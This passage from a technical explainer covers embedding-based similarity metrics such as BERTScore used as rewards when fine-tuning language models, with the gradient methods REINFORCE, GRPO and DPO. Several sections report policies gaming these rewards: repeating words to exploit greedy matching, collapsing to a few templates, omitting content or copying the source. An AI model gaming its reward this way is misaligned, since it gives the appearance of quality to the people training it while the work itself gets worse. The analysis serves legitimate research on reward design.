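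When this was the only reward, the policy repeated function words and punctuation, so Schmidt and Hofmann gave it a weight of 0.25 and BLEU 0.75. They measured fluency by perplexity under GPT-2, which is lower when that model gives the sentences a higher probability. Perplexity was 118 for the mixture, 224 for BLEU alone and 111 for real sentences from the novels. But the mixture produced sentences that were nearly all alike. Direct speech made up 95% of its output, compared with 40% of the training data, and many sentences followed a few templates, such as a name followed by a threat. With BLEU alone, the share of direct speech was 99%, so the embeddings were not the cause. This was a harder test than summarising or answering questions, because a policy that writes without a prompt can earn a high reward by repeating one kind of good sentence.

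### Greedy matching and its remedy

Greedy matching risks rewarding repetition, because several answer tokens can match the same reference token. Suppose the answer in the worked example is "consumers prefer imported cars cars cars", and each extra "cars" also has a cosine of 0.95 with the reference's "cars". Precision rises from 0.85 to 0.88, recall stays at 0.85, and $F_1$ rises to 0.87. BLEU clips its counts to prevent repetition from raising the score in this way.

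Jin and Gildea (2022), in *Rewarding Semantic Similarity under Optimized Alignments for AMR-to-Text Generation*, replaced the greedy step with a one-to-one alignment. Each answer token may pair with at most one reference token and vice versa, and an algorithm finds the set of pairs with the smallest total distance. Unpaired tokens get no credit. In the example, the two extra words now add nothing to the sum but still count towards the length, so precision drops to 0.57 and $F_1$ to 0.68. Jin and Gildea also tried a soft alignment, which can split one token's weight among several others.

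They tested these rewards on generating sentences from Abstract Meaning Representations, graphs that record who does what to whom but leave out most of the wording. The policy was a T5 model with 60 million parameters, trained on about 36,000 pairs. Every reinforcement learning run combined the reward with the supervised loss, at weights of 0.3 and 0.7.

| Training signal | BLEU | METEOR | chrF | BLEURT |
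|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised loss only | 36.37 | 39.94 | 65.68 | 56.30 |
| With BLEU reward | 37.06 | 40.30 | 66.19 | 56.08 |
| With greedy matching, as in BERTScore | 36.06 | 39.85 | 65.23 | 55.45 |
| With soft alignment | 36.91 | 40.34 | 66.07 | 55.96 |
| With one-to-one alignment | 37.65 | 40.61 | 66.55 | 57.01 |

Rewarding greedy matching gave worse results than using no reinforcement learning, while rewarding one-to-one alignment gave the best results on all four measures, including a higher BLEU score than the BLEU reward produced. The differences are modest, and no human judges compared the sentences.

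The result seems to conflict with that of Li and colleagues, whose BERTScore reward reduced repetition. The choice of vectors may explain the difference. To save memory, Jin and Gildea used the T5 model's own lowest-level token embeddings, which do not reflect context. A repeated word therefore has the same vector each time and always matches perfectly. In BERT's higher layers, the second "cars" in "cars cars" has a somewhat different vector from the first, so repetition earns a lower reward. Jin and Gildea themselves suggest that news text suited BERT's embeddings unusually well.

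Zhang and colleagues also compared greedy matching with an optimised alignment, and found that neither agreed consistently better with human ratings of translations. That comparison used finished translation systems, whose training had not rewarded exploiting greedy matching.

### One vector per text

A sentence embedding represents a whole text by a single vector. The usual way to get one is mean pooling, which averages the token vectors. The similarity of two texts is then a single cosine:

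$$\text{sim} = \cos\!\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{u}_i,\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{v}_j\right)$$

*CDAE* (2026) applies mean pooling to BERT and to SimCSE and Sentence-BERT, two encoders further trained to produce sentence embeddings. Comparing the pooled vectors requires no token alignment and works across languages if the encoder does. An answer can also present the reference's points in a different order with little effect on its score. PrefBERT, which a later section covers, trains an encoder on human ratings of answers.

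Averaging token vectors discards their order. If the vectors did not depend on context, "the snake bites the tiger" and "the tiger bites the snake" would have identical averages. Real encoders preserve some of the difference, because they give "snake" a different vector when it bites than when it is bitten. Averaging also dilutes small changes. In a 200-token answer, a change to one token's vector moves the average by only 1/200 of that change, plus the effect of any resulting changes to the neighbouring tokens' vectors.

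*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with SONAR, an encoder for whole sentences. In a long sentence about university grants, changing the statement that more funding "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences gave 0.98, so the contradictory pair scored higher than the pair that agreed.

Unrelated texts of one genre also score high, and averaging makes this worse. Suppose that every token vector in customer-service replies has a shared part of length 0.5, for the topic and tone of such replies, and an individual part of length 1. Two unrelated tokens have a cosine of $0.25/1.25 = 0.20$. When we average 50 tokens, the shared part stays the same, but the individual parts largely cancel out, leaving a length of about $1/\sqrt{50}$. The cosine between two replies is then

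$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 1/50} = 0.93,$$

even if one is about a refund and the other about a lost password. Encoders trained for sentence similarity reduce this effect by learning to push unrelated texts apart, but how far they do so varies. *CDAE* warns that raw cosines from different encoders are not comparable for this reason among others. A reward of 0.8 may be excellent with one encoder and no better than chance with another.

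### Early tests with altered texts

Researchers test what a metric misses by altering a text in a controlled way and checking whether the score changes. Zhang and colleagues used pairs of questions built by swapping words, such as flights "from New York to Florida" and "from Florida to New York", and measured the probability that a true paraphrase outscores a false one, where 0.5 is chance. BERTScore fell from 0.76 on ordinary questions to 0.69 on these pairs, while BLEU fell from 0.71 to 0.53. Context in the vectors therefore helps with word order, but a BERT model trained specifically on such pairs reached 0.83.

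Zhang and colleagues also ranked 560 translations from most to least similar to their references, once by human ratings and once by BERTScore. One reference said that a lack of German made it hard to find a job, but the translation said "English" instead of "German". Human raters ranked this translation 558th, while BERTScore ranked it 131st. BERTScore made the opposite mistake when a translation gave a man's height as "1,80 metres" and the reference gave it as "5ft 11in". The heights are equivalent, and people ranked the translation 124th, but BERTScore ranked it 551st.

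Other tests found the same kinds of errors. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) reports that BERTScore was not robust to added negations, antonyms, or changed names and numbers in translations. *RoMe* (2022) reports results for texts in which named entities had been replaced. BERTScore's rank correlation with human ratings of these texts was between 0.07 and 0.11, and BLEU's was between 0.04 and 0.06, so both were nearly useless for scoring them. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes a study that added errors to sentences step by step. The scores of several metrics fell as most kinds of error accumulated but stayed relatively high for negation.

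In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) shortened reference-quality news summaries to see whether metrics would score them lower. BERTScore's precision and $F_1$ did not drop, and neither did ROUGE-L. BERTScore's recall did drop, but it failed another test, in which the "summary" was a copy of the source text. A policy rewarded with $F_1$ may therefore learn to leave things out, and one rewarded with recall may learn to include everything.

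### Tests of current embedding models

Newer encoders have the same weaknesses to varying degrees. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 sentence-embedding models. Its program converted a sentence into a meaning graph, made one change to the graph, and generated a new sentence from it. A model failed if it placed the altered sentence at least as close to the original as it placed a true paraphrase.

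| Change to the sentence | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Replacing a word with its antonym | 31% |
| Adding a negation | 29% |
| Swapping two roles, such as biter and bitten | 21% |
| Leaving out a detail | 10% |
| Replacing a word with a more general one, such as "snake" with "animal" | 9% |

The most serious changes in meaning thus caused the most failures. Scores also depended heavily on the paraphrases. In one dataset, the paraphrases shared most of their words with the originals, and 20 of the 29 models scored above 0.90 overall. In the other, ChatGPT had written paraphrases with more varied wording, and only one model scored above 0.80, while six scored below 0.50. When a metric is used as a reward, the harder case arises whenever a correct answer uses different words from the reference.

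Embedding models also have trouble with numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested 13 of them on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. The models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models built on large language models averaged 56%, and those built on encoders such as BERT averaged 51%. These results overstate the problem for rewards, because the test requires a model to work out that 20 is more than 15, whereas a reference answer would contain the number itself, and an exact copy of it would raise the similarity. But the results give no reason to expect that 19% would score higher than 5% against a reference of 20%.

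Many of these tests vary both the meaning of a sentence and how many of its words change. Reversing a sentence often takes a single word, whereas a paraphrase may replace nearly all of them, so a paraphrase may score low only because more of its words changed. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) controls for this by inserting either "not" or a harmless word at the same place in a sentence. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured how much the problem affects results. When reversed instructions kept most of the original's wording and faithful ones did not, the probability that a faithful version scored higher was zero in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder and task, and at most 4% in the rest. When wording was balanced between the two groups, the probability ranged from 44% to 82%. In a direct comparison of reversals and paraphrases with equally high word overlap, the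 two best encoders reached 79% to 90%.

Good encoders therefore represent negation, but differences in wording can mask it. Frias also tested a deployed program that compared rewritten instructions with the originals, and it missed all 56 changes of meaning. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" left a cosine similarity of 0.96. Harmful changes scored from 0.83 to nearly 1 and faithful rewrites from 0.87 to 0.99, so no threshold could have separated them well. Weakening "must" to "should" and changing a quantity were even harder to detect than negation. The samples were small, with ten pairs in each group of the balanced test, and one person labelled them all.

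For a similarity reward, the balanced result applies when the sampled answers all stay about equally close to the reference's wording. When some answers paraphrase freely and others copy, the unbalanced result is a better guide, and a copy with one wrong word is likely to score higher than a correct paraphrase. General leaderboards are of limited help in choosing an encoder that can tell the two apart. The best small model on MTEB, a widely used embedding benchmark, ranked only about twentieth of 29 in the tests by Li, Michail and colleagues.

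## How a similarity score changes the model's weights

A similarity metric produces one score for a finished answer, and training has to turn that score into a small change to each of the policy's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss is a smooth function of the probabilities that the policy assigns to the reference's tokens, so the gradient of the loss gives the direction to move each weight. A similarity reward has no such gradient because the metric takes the answer's words as input, not the policy's probabilities.

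### Why the score cannot be differentiated

Suppose the policy gives "cars" a probability of 0.60 and "vehicles" a probability of 0.40, and it draws "cars". A tiny change to the weights might move the probabilities to 0.61 and 0.39, but the answer still contains "cars", so its score stays the same. A larger change might switch the word to "vehicles", and the score would jump. The score of a sampled text, as a function of the weights, is therefore flat with occasional steps, and its gradient is zero or undefined. *BERTTune* (Jauregi Unanue, Parnell and Piccardi, 2021) points out that this is true even of BERTScore, whose arithmetic is smooth but starts from words the policy has already chosen.

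The average score, however, changes smoothly with the model's weights. If a prompt's two possible answers score 0.90 and 0.80, a policy that writes the first one 60% of the time averages 0.860, and one that writes it 61% of the time averages 0.861. The two scores are fixed and only the probabilities depend on the weights, so training can follow the gradient of the average without differentiating the metric.

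### REINFORCE

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the calculation step by step. For one prompt $x$, the average reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y), \qquad \nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

No program can compute the second sum, because it runs over every possible text. But the derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, so we can replace $\nabla \pi$ with $\pi \nabla \log \pi$:

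$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

This is an average over answers sampled from the policy, so a handful of samples gives an unbiased estimate. The method is called REINFORCE and dates from 1992. The term $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction that supervised fine-tuning would take if $y$ were the reference answer. REINFORCE therefore amounts to fine-tuning the policy on its own answers, with each answer weighted by its reward.

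Used directly, these weights work badly for BERTScore. Nearly all raw BERTScores are close to 0.88, so every sampled answer gets a strong push upwards, and the policy improves only because good answers get a slightly stronger push than bad ones. The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward. This leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on the answer, because the probabilities always sum to 1:

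$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The baseline changes how noisy the gradient estimate is. For four answers with BERTScores of 0.86, 0.87, 0.88 and 0.91, the average squared weight is 0.775 without a baseline. With a baseline of 0.88 it is 0.00035, about 2,200 times smaller, and the variance of the gradient estimate falls by roughly the same factor. The best simple baseline is close to the policy's average reward on the same prompt, because some prompts get higher scores than others whatever the policy writes.

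Two earlier methods differ from this mainly in their baselines. Minimum risk training, which comes from machine translation, samples several translations, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and minimises the average error under those probabilities. The baseline in its gradient is the group's weighted average error. Self-critical training, which began with image captions, uses as its baseline the score of the text the policy produces when it always picks the most probable word. If that text scores 0.88, a sample that scores 0.91 gets a weight of 0.03 and one that scores 0.86 gets a weight of −0.02.

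In tests with reward models, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) found that plain REINFORCE beat PPO, the more elaborate algorithm that was standard at the time, by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. Researchers had long thought REINFORCE too noisy for language. Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, for example, cite high variance and trouble converging when each update relies on one or a few samples. *Back to Basics*, the 2024 paper, argues that this experience came from policies that started with random or weak weights. A pretrained model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so its samples vary much less.

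### GRPO

PPO trains a second network to predict the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek used to train its R1-Zero model, dispenses with that network and takes the baseline from other answers to the same prompt. It is the usual choice in recent work on similarity rewards, including BLEUBERI. One round of training on a prompt goes as follows:

1. The policy samples a group of $G$ answers, $y_1, \dots, y_G$.
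2. The metric compares each answer with the reference and returns the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean $\mu$ from each reward.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$, which gives the advantage $A_i = (r_i - \mu)/\sigma$.
5. It raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one.

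The full objective for step 5 is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|y_i|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \min\!\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\, \text{KL},$$

where $|y_i|$ is the length of answer $i$ in tokens and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of its token $t$ under the current weights divided by the probability when the policy wrote it. The ratio starts at 1 and moves away from it if the program uses the same samples for several updates. Clipping limits that movement. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token in a good answer stops contributing once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token in a bad answer stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. Clipping may matter little in practice. Ahmadian and colleagues found that it affected less than 5% of the loss in their PPO runs, and that turning it off made no meaningful difference.

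The last term penalizes the model for drifting from its starting version. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the drift, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if the best answer in a group contains one false sentence, the update reinforces that sentence along with the rest. This partly evens out over many samples, because a sentence that appears as often in poor answers as in good ones is reinforced by some updates and discouraged by others. The factor $1/|y_i|$ also weakens the penalty on each token of a long bad answer. With an advantage of −1, each token is pushed down by 1/100 in a 100-token answer but by only 1/400 in a 400-token answer. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) averages over all the group's tokens together to avoid this length bias.

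### A worked example

The table shows the calculation for the four BERTScores above, which have a mean of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 0.0187. The right-hand columns repeat the calculation after rescaling the scores with a baseline of 0.83, an option in the BERTScore program that spreads them out.

| Answer | BERTScore | Minus the mean | Advantage | Rescaled score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
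| 1 | 0.86 | −0.02 | −1.07 | 0.18 | −1.07 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.01 | −0.53 | 0.24 | −0.53 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 1.60 | 0.47 | 1.60 |

Answer 4 gets a strong push upwards and answer 1 a weaker push downwards. Answer 3 has no effect on the weights, although it may be perfectly good. Advantages within a group always sum to zero, so even a group of four excellent answers has at least one that training discourages, unless all four have the same score. (A program that divides by $G-1$ when it computes the standard deviation would give −0.93, −0.46, 0 and 1.39, with the same pattern.)

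### Linear rescaling changes nothing

Rescaling the scores doesn't change the advantages, because subtracting the mean removes any constant added to the scores and dividing by the standard deviation removes any positive factor. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) note in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that this holds for any rewards. A trainer who uses BERTScore alone with GRPO therefore gains nothing by rescaling it, and the high raw scores that make BERTScore hard to read do not in themselves harm training. A nonlinear change, such as squaring the scores, alters the advantages.

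Scale matters again if the trainer leaves out the division. Without it, training maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL penalty, and the best possible policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.04$, which Vojnovic and Yun give as the default in a widely used software library, an answer with a BERTScore of 0.91 gains a factor of $e^{0.05/0.04} \approx 3.5$ over one with 0.86. After rescaling, the same two scores are 0.29 apart and the factor is about 1,600. The policy would stay fairly close to the starting model with the raw scores, but would produce almost nothing except the top-scoring answer with the rescaled ones.

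### Small differences at full strength

The division that makes the scale irrelevant also removes the difference between a large gap in scores and a trivial one. BERTScores of 0.880, 0.881, 0.882 and 0.885 have exactly the same advantages as the four in the table, although they are ten times closer together. The effect is strongest in groups of two. Vojnovic and Yun show that the advantages are then always +1 and −1, whether the scores are 0.2 and 0.9 or 0.880 and 0.881.

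Dividing by the spread of rewards can do harm because small differences in the metric don't always reflect differences in quality. Li, Zhang and colleagues model each reward as the answer's true value plus noise. Suppose neutral choices of wording add noise to BERTScore with a standard deviation of 0.010, and real differences in quality have a standard deviation of 0.016. The total standard deviation is then about 0.019, as in the table, and noise accounts for a little over a quarter of the variance. When all four answers to a prompt are equally good, noise accounts for all of the variance, but the division makes the advantages just as large. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a lower bound on the squared error of the normalised gradient, which quadruples if the spread of rewards halves and the noise stays the same.

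Right-or-wrong rewards are less exposed to this problem. According to *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), their standard deviation varies by a factor of at most 1.51 across groups of eight that contain both right and wrong answers. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the advantages are zero and the prompt has no effect. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimate that this happens to 44% of groups of eight on a large collection of maths problems. BERTScore almost never gives two different answers identical scores, so almost every prompt produces a full-sized update, including prompts from which the model has nothing to learn.

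The obvious fix is to drop the division, as the variant Dr. GRPO does. Li, Zhang and colleagues tried this with a reward model, whose scores, like similarity scores, are graded and noisy. Their 8-billion-parameter policy's win rate rose from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, and from 61% to 68% on creative-writing prompts. On mathematics, with right-or-wrong rewards, the division made no difference. Lambert points out that, with such rewards, dropping the division gives less weight to hard questions that the policy seldom answers correctly, although its few correct answers may be especially useful.

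*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* has evidence for and against the division. Its policies recommend lists of items, and one reward is the share of people who named an item. After division, an item that one person in 40 named can receive the same advantage as an item that all 40 named. One run with this reward went badly wrong, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose from 0.6 to 47. But another model trained normally once the method also controlled the length of the lists, and the division improved that model's results.

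*Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison for text similarity, using the neural metric BLEURT as the reward. Dr. GRPO, which also removes the $1/|y_i|$ factor, did better than GRPO on translation, averaging 0.748 against 0.719 on COMET, a metric not used in training. On news summaries, it was slightly ahead with one base model (0.416 against 0.410 on a version of ROUGE-L) and behind with the other (0.232 against 0.247). The paper also reports GRPO runs with random numbers as the reward. Llama's summary scores fell from 0.362 to 0.329, while average translation scores rose from 0.616 to 0.638. An improvement in a metric after training is therefore weak evidence that the reward was informative, unless the experiment includes a run with random rewards.

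A common complaint about BERTScore is that it gives similar scores to clearly better and clearly worse answers. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang et al., 2025) makes this objection to both BERTScore and ROUGE. With GRPO, similar scores are enough if they rank the answers correctly, because dividing by the group's standard deviation widens the gap. But noise can easily reverse a narrow gap. If two answers differ by 0.01 and each score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the worse answer gets the higher score about 24% of the time. A trainer could skip prompts whose scores barely differ, but would have to choose a minimum difference.

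### Preference pairs and DPO

A metric can also guide training without a reward at each step. The trainer samples several answers to each prompt in advance, ranks them by similarity to the reference, and keeps a high-scoring answer $y_+$ and a low-scoring one $y_-$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then adjusts the policy to minimise

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_- \mid x)}\right),$$

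where $\sigma$ is the logistic function here, not a standard deviation. The first fraction measures how much more likely the preferred answer has become since the start of training, and the second does the same for the rejected one. At first both fractions are 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the policy doubles the probability of $y_+$ while halving that of $y_-$, the loss falls to 0.63. The loss can also fall when both answers become less likely, provided that the rejected one drops further.

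Of the four answers in the worked example, the trainer would keep answers 4 and 1 and discard the two that scored between them. DPO uses only the order of the scores, because it was designed for human preferences, which come as plain choices between two texts. A pair scoring 0.885 and 0.880 therefore counts as much as a pair scoring 0.91 and 0.86, though the trainer can easily leave out pairs with small gaps before training.

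DPO takes less compute than GRPO because the policy doesn't have to write new answers during training, but the preference pairs go out of date as the policy changes. Ahmadian and colleagues found that a version of REINFORCE that samples fresh answers consistently outperformed DPO, though their preferences came from people and their rewards from a reward model. A later section describes an experiment that used BERTScore to build DPO pairs.

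### BERTScore as a differentiable loss

*BERTTune* avoids sampling in a different way, by never settling on a word. At each position, a translation model has a probability $p_i$ for every word $i$ in its vocabulary. BERTScore's encoder normally starts by looking up a vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ for the chosen word. Jauregi Unanue and colleagues instead gave the encoder the average vector

$$\bar{\mathbf{e}} = \sum_i p_i\, \mathbf{e}_i.$$

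If the model gives "cars" 0.6 and "vehicles" 0.4, the encoder receives a mixture of the two words' vectors in those proportions. This makes every step from the probabilities to the final score differentiable. The loss is the negative of BERTScore's $F_1$, and its gradient passes back through the encoder, whose weights stay fixed, into the translation model. This gradient carries more information than a policy gradient. It can indicate that "automobiles" would have scored better at that position, even if the model never wrote it, whereas REINFORCE only uses the relative scores of whole answers.

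The mixtures are also the method's weak point, because an encoder trained on real words may represent them poorly. Jauregi Unanue and colleagues tried two ways to make the mixtures more like single words. Sparsemax sets many small probabilities to exactly zero. Gumbel-Softmax adds random noise to the log-probabilities and then sharpens them, so nearly all the weight falls on one randomly selected word.

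In fine-tuning experiments on translation models for four language pairs, Gumbel-Softmax gave the best results in most cases. From German to English, BERTScore rose from 77.56 to 78.32 and BLEU from 33.61 to 33.97. From English to Turkish, BLEU rose from 17.68 to 18.26, while results from English to Spanish changed little. On German validation data, the gains in BERTScore peaked in the second pass through the data and vanished by the fourth, and BLEU declined over the same period.

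The method requires the policy and the encoder to share a vocabulary, which rules out most combinations of a chat model and a BERT-style encoder. For speed, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues also had the model predict each word given the reference's previous words, as in supervised fine-tuning, so this version of the method does not remove exposure bias.

### When many answers are good

All these methods push the policy towards higher similarity to the reference. When a prompt has a single good answer, the target is clear. When it has many, the reference is only one of the texts that a competent writer might have produced, and the policy cannot know which one it will be. Write $q(z \mid x)$ for the probability that the reference is $z$, and $s(y,z)$ for the similarity of answer $y$ to it. The average reward of $y$ is then

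$$\bar{s}(y) = \sum_z q(z \mid x)\, s(y,z),$$

and the policy earns most by always writing the answer with the highest $\bar{s}$. That answer has the greatest average similarity to all the possible references.

A policy has to learn habits that work across thousands of similar prompts, and the references for those prompts behave like random draws. This holds even though a dataset usually contains only one reference per prompt, which the policy could in principle memorise.

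The same rule has long been used to choose among finished outputs, where it is called minimum Bayes risk decoding. In its ideal form, described in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025), the rule chooses the text with the highest expected similarity over the distribution of human references. That distribution is unknown, so in practice the model writes, say, 32 candidates, and a program picks the one most similar on average to the others. BERTScore is one of the usual similarity measures, according to *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025). If the similarity is 1 for identical final answers and 0 otherwise, the rule becomes a majority vote, as *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) notes.

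Suppose a user asks where to go for a day trip from Lisbon, and three reference answers are equally likely. A and B both recommend the palaces of Sintra, in similar words, while C recommends the beaches. Answer D says a little about both the palaces and the beaches.

| Answer | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Sintra | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.73 |
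| B: Sintra | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.73 |
| C: beaches | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.53 |
| D: blend | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.77 |

D has the highest average, although it is not among the three references. Minimum Bayes risk decoding could only pick D if the model had already written it as a candidate, whereas training can gradually shift the policy towards texts it seldom wrote before. Someone who wants an overview may prefer the blend, but someone who asked for a single recommendation would not, and a blend of two incompatible recipes would be useless.

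The BERTScore program scores each answer against all the references and keeps the best match. Doing that here would remove the blend's advantage, because A, B and C would each score 1 and D only 0.8. But a policy that always wrote A would get the same reward as one that varied among A, B and C, so the reward would still do nothing to preserve variety.

Supervised fine-tuning has a different optimum. Its average loss, $-\sum_z q(z \mid x) \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)$, is lowest when $\pi_\theta$ equals $q$, so the best policy here writes A, B and C a third of the time each. That policy's average similarity to a random reference is only 0.67, so a similarity reward would pull the model away from this even split. A KL penalty weakens this pull. If the starting model writes the three answers equally often and never writes D, the formula for the best policy with $\beta = 0.1$ gives A and B 47% each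 and C 6%.

Other rewards can also reduce variety. When Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with a reward model and ordinary GRPO, its average number of distinct answers per prompt fell from 5.28 to 2.08. Training on any fixed reward favours the highest-scoring answers, and similarity is unusual only in favouring answers near the middle of the references. Schmidt and Hofmann trained a policy to write sentences without a prompt, and they added a bonus for the randomness of its output because it would otherwise have settled on a single good sentence.

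The pull towards the centre is useful when the possible answers differ mainly in their errors, because mistakes tend to vary more than correct content does. Ichihara and colleagues used this to train without references, rewarding each of the policy's samples for its average BLEURT similarity to the rest of the group. The average COMET score for translation rose from 0.616 to 0.719. Minimum Bayes risk decoding reached 0.711, but it needed 32 candidates per sentence, while the trained policy needed only one. Llama's overlap with human references on news summaries rose from 0.362 to 0.410, and its accuracy on a Japanese multiple-choice test of social bias rose from 42.6% to 49.0%. The method depends on a policy whose samples are already mostly sound. In the summarisation test, the two smallest models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, got worse.

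## Reference answers: where they come from and how they shape the score

Trainers have to supply a reference answer for every training prompt, unless the policy's own samples serve as references for one another. They can pay people to write the answers, take them from existing instruction datasets, or generate them with a stronger model.

### Sources of references

Chang and colleagues took their main references from the supervised fine-tuning data of Tulu 3, which contains 939,000 prompts with answers. They kept five of its 18 sources, removed prompts and answers shorter than 10 tokens or longer than 512, and sampled about 50,000 pairs:

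| Source | Pairs | Author of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN v2, older research datasets recast as instructions | 13,706 | mostly people |
| No Robots | 7,403 | people |
| OpenAssistant Guanaco | 1,479 | people |
| Tulu 3 Persona IF | 13,706 | a language model |
| WildChat GPT-4 | 13,706 | GPT-4 |

They count 45.2% of the answers as human-written, which is the combined share of the first three sources.

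Buying references from a model is cheap. Chang and colleagues paid $237 for answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, $92 for o4-mini's, $23 for DeepSeek-V3's and nothing for Gemini 2.5 Pro's, all for the same prompts. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, paid about $40 for 60,000 answers from DeepSeek-V3. These sums are tiny compared with Lambert's estimate of the cost of human preference data.

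References written by people can be worse than model output. Many summarisation experiments use the highlights that CNN and the Daily Mail printed with their articles. *References Matter* (2025) scored these highlights against ten summaries written by crowd workers. On word-overlap metrics, the highlights scored below the output of every summarisation system tested, with one exception. In a separate test on 48 documents, three students rated summaries by people and by four language models without knowing which was which. Claude 3.5's summaries averaged 4.75 out of 5 for coherence and the human ones 4.54, though the two tied on factual consistency. If a policy already writes better than its references, a similarity reward will make its writing worse.

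### What the references pass on

Training a smaller model to imitate a stronger one is called distillation. The term usually refers to supervised fine-tuning on the stronger model's answers, but a similarity reward serves the same purpose when the stronger model writes the references.

In Plashchinsky's *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025), a "parent" model, GPT-4o mini, answered each prompt, and a "child" model, GPT-2, received a reward equal to the cosine similarity between its answer's embedding and the parent's. On five small tasks, such as giving the opposite of an adjective, the child's reward rose, whereas a reward for exactly correct answers stayed near zero because the child almost never produced one. The paper reports only reward curves and related training statistics, which do not establish how often the child was right. Plashchinsky warns that the child cannot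 systematically outperform the parent on this measure and will reproduce the parent's systematic errors, biases and safety problems.

The policy can learn a quirk of the references only if it is systematic. If a few references get a date wrong, each in its own way, the policy cannot predict the mistakes, and the correct date still has the highest average similarity. But the policy can learn to add a disclaimer to every medical answer if the reference author always does so.

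Some closed models, including Gemini, refused a few of the prompts that Chang and colleagues sent them. When a refusal is used as the reference, refusing earns the highest reward, even if the request was harmless. Their main experiment showed no sign that this increased refusals. The 7-billion-parameter policy trained on BLEU refused 2.3% of benchmark prompts, compared with 4.3% for the one trained on a reward model.

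Some habits don't come from the references. The same BLEU-trained policy began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", though the word appeared in under 1% of its references. Chang and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning amplified a tendency from pretraining.

When a stronger model writes the references, the policy also learns that model's interpretation of what the user wants. Suppose a user asks for a better version of an email, and the stronger model makes it shorter. A policy that makes the email more polite will score lower, although the user may have wanted a more polite email. The stronger model's choice reflects its training, including any preferences its developer collected. Jiang and colleagues also use a language model to extract the keywords and style features that their reward checks, so the extracting model's judgement affects the reward too.

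### Combining several references

One reference covers only a small part of the range of good answers. *References Matter* found that human summaries of the same news article had an average ROUGE-L of only 28.5 out of 100 when scored against one another. The study also ranked 20 summarisation systems repeatedly, each time drawing one human reference per article at random, and compared the rankings by Kendall correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.38 for BLEU, 0.62 for ROUGE-L and 0.79 for BERTScore. Using more references made the rankings more stable, but ROUGE needed five to ten to be as stable as BERTScore with one.

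When there are several references, BLEU pools their n-grams, BERTScore keeps the best single match, and ROUGE programs offer either the maximum or the mean score.

The choice matters most when references disagree. Suppose two models give different opening hours for a museum:

- Reference 1: "The museum opens at nine and closes at five"
- Reference 2: "It opens at ten and closes at four"

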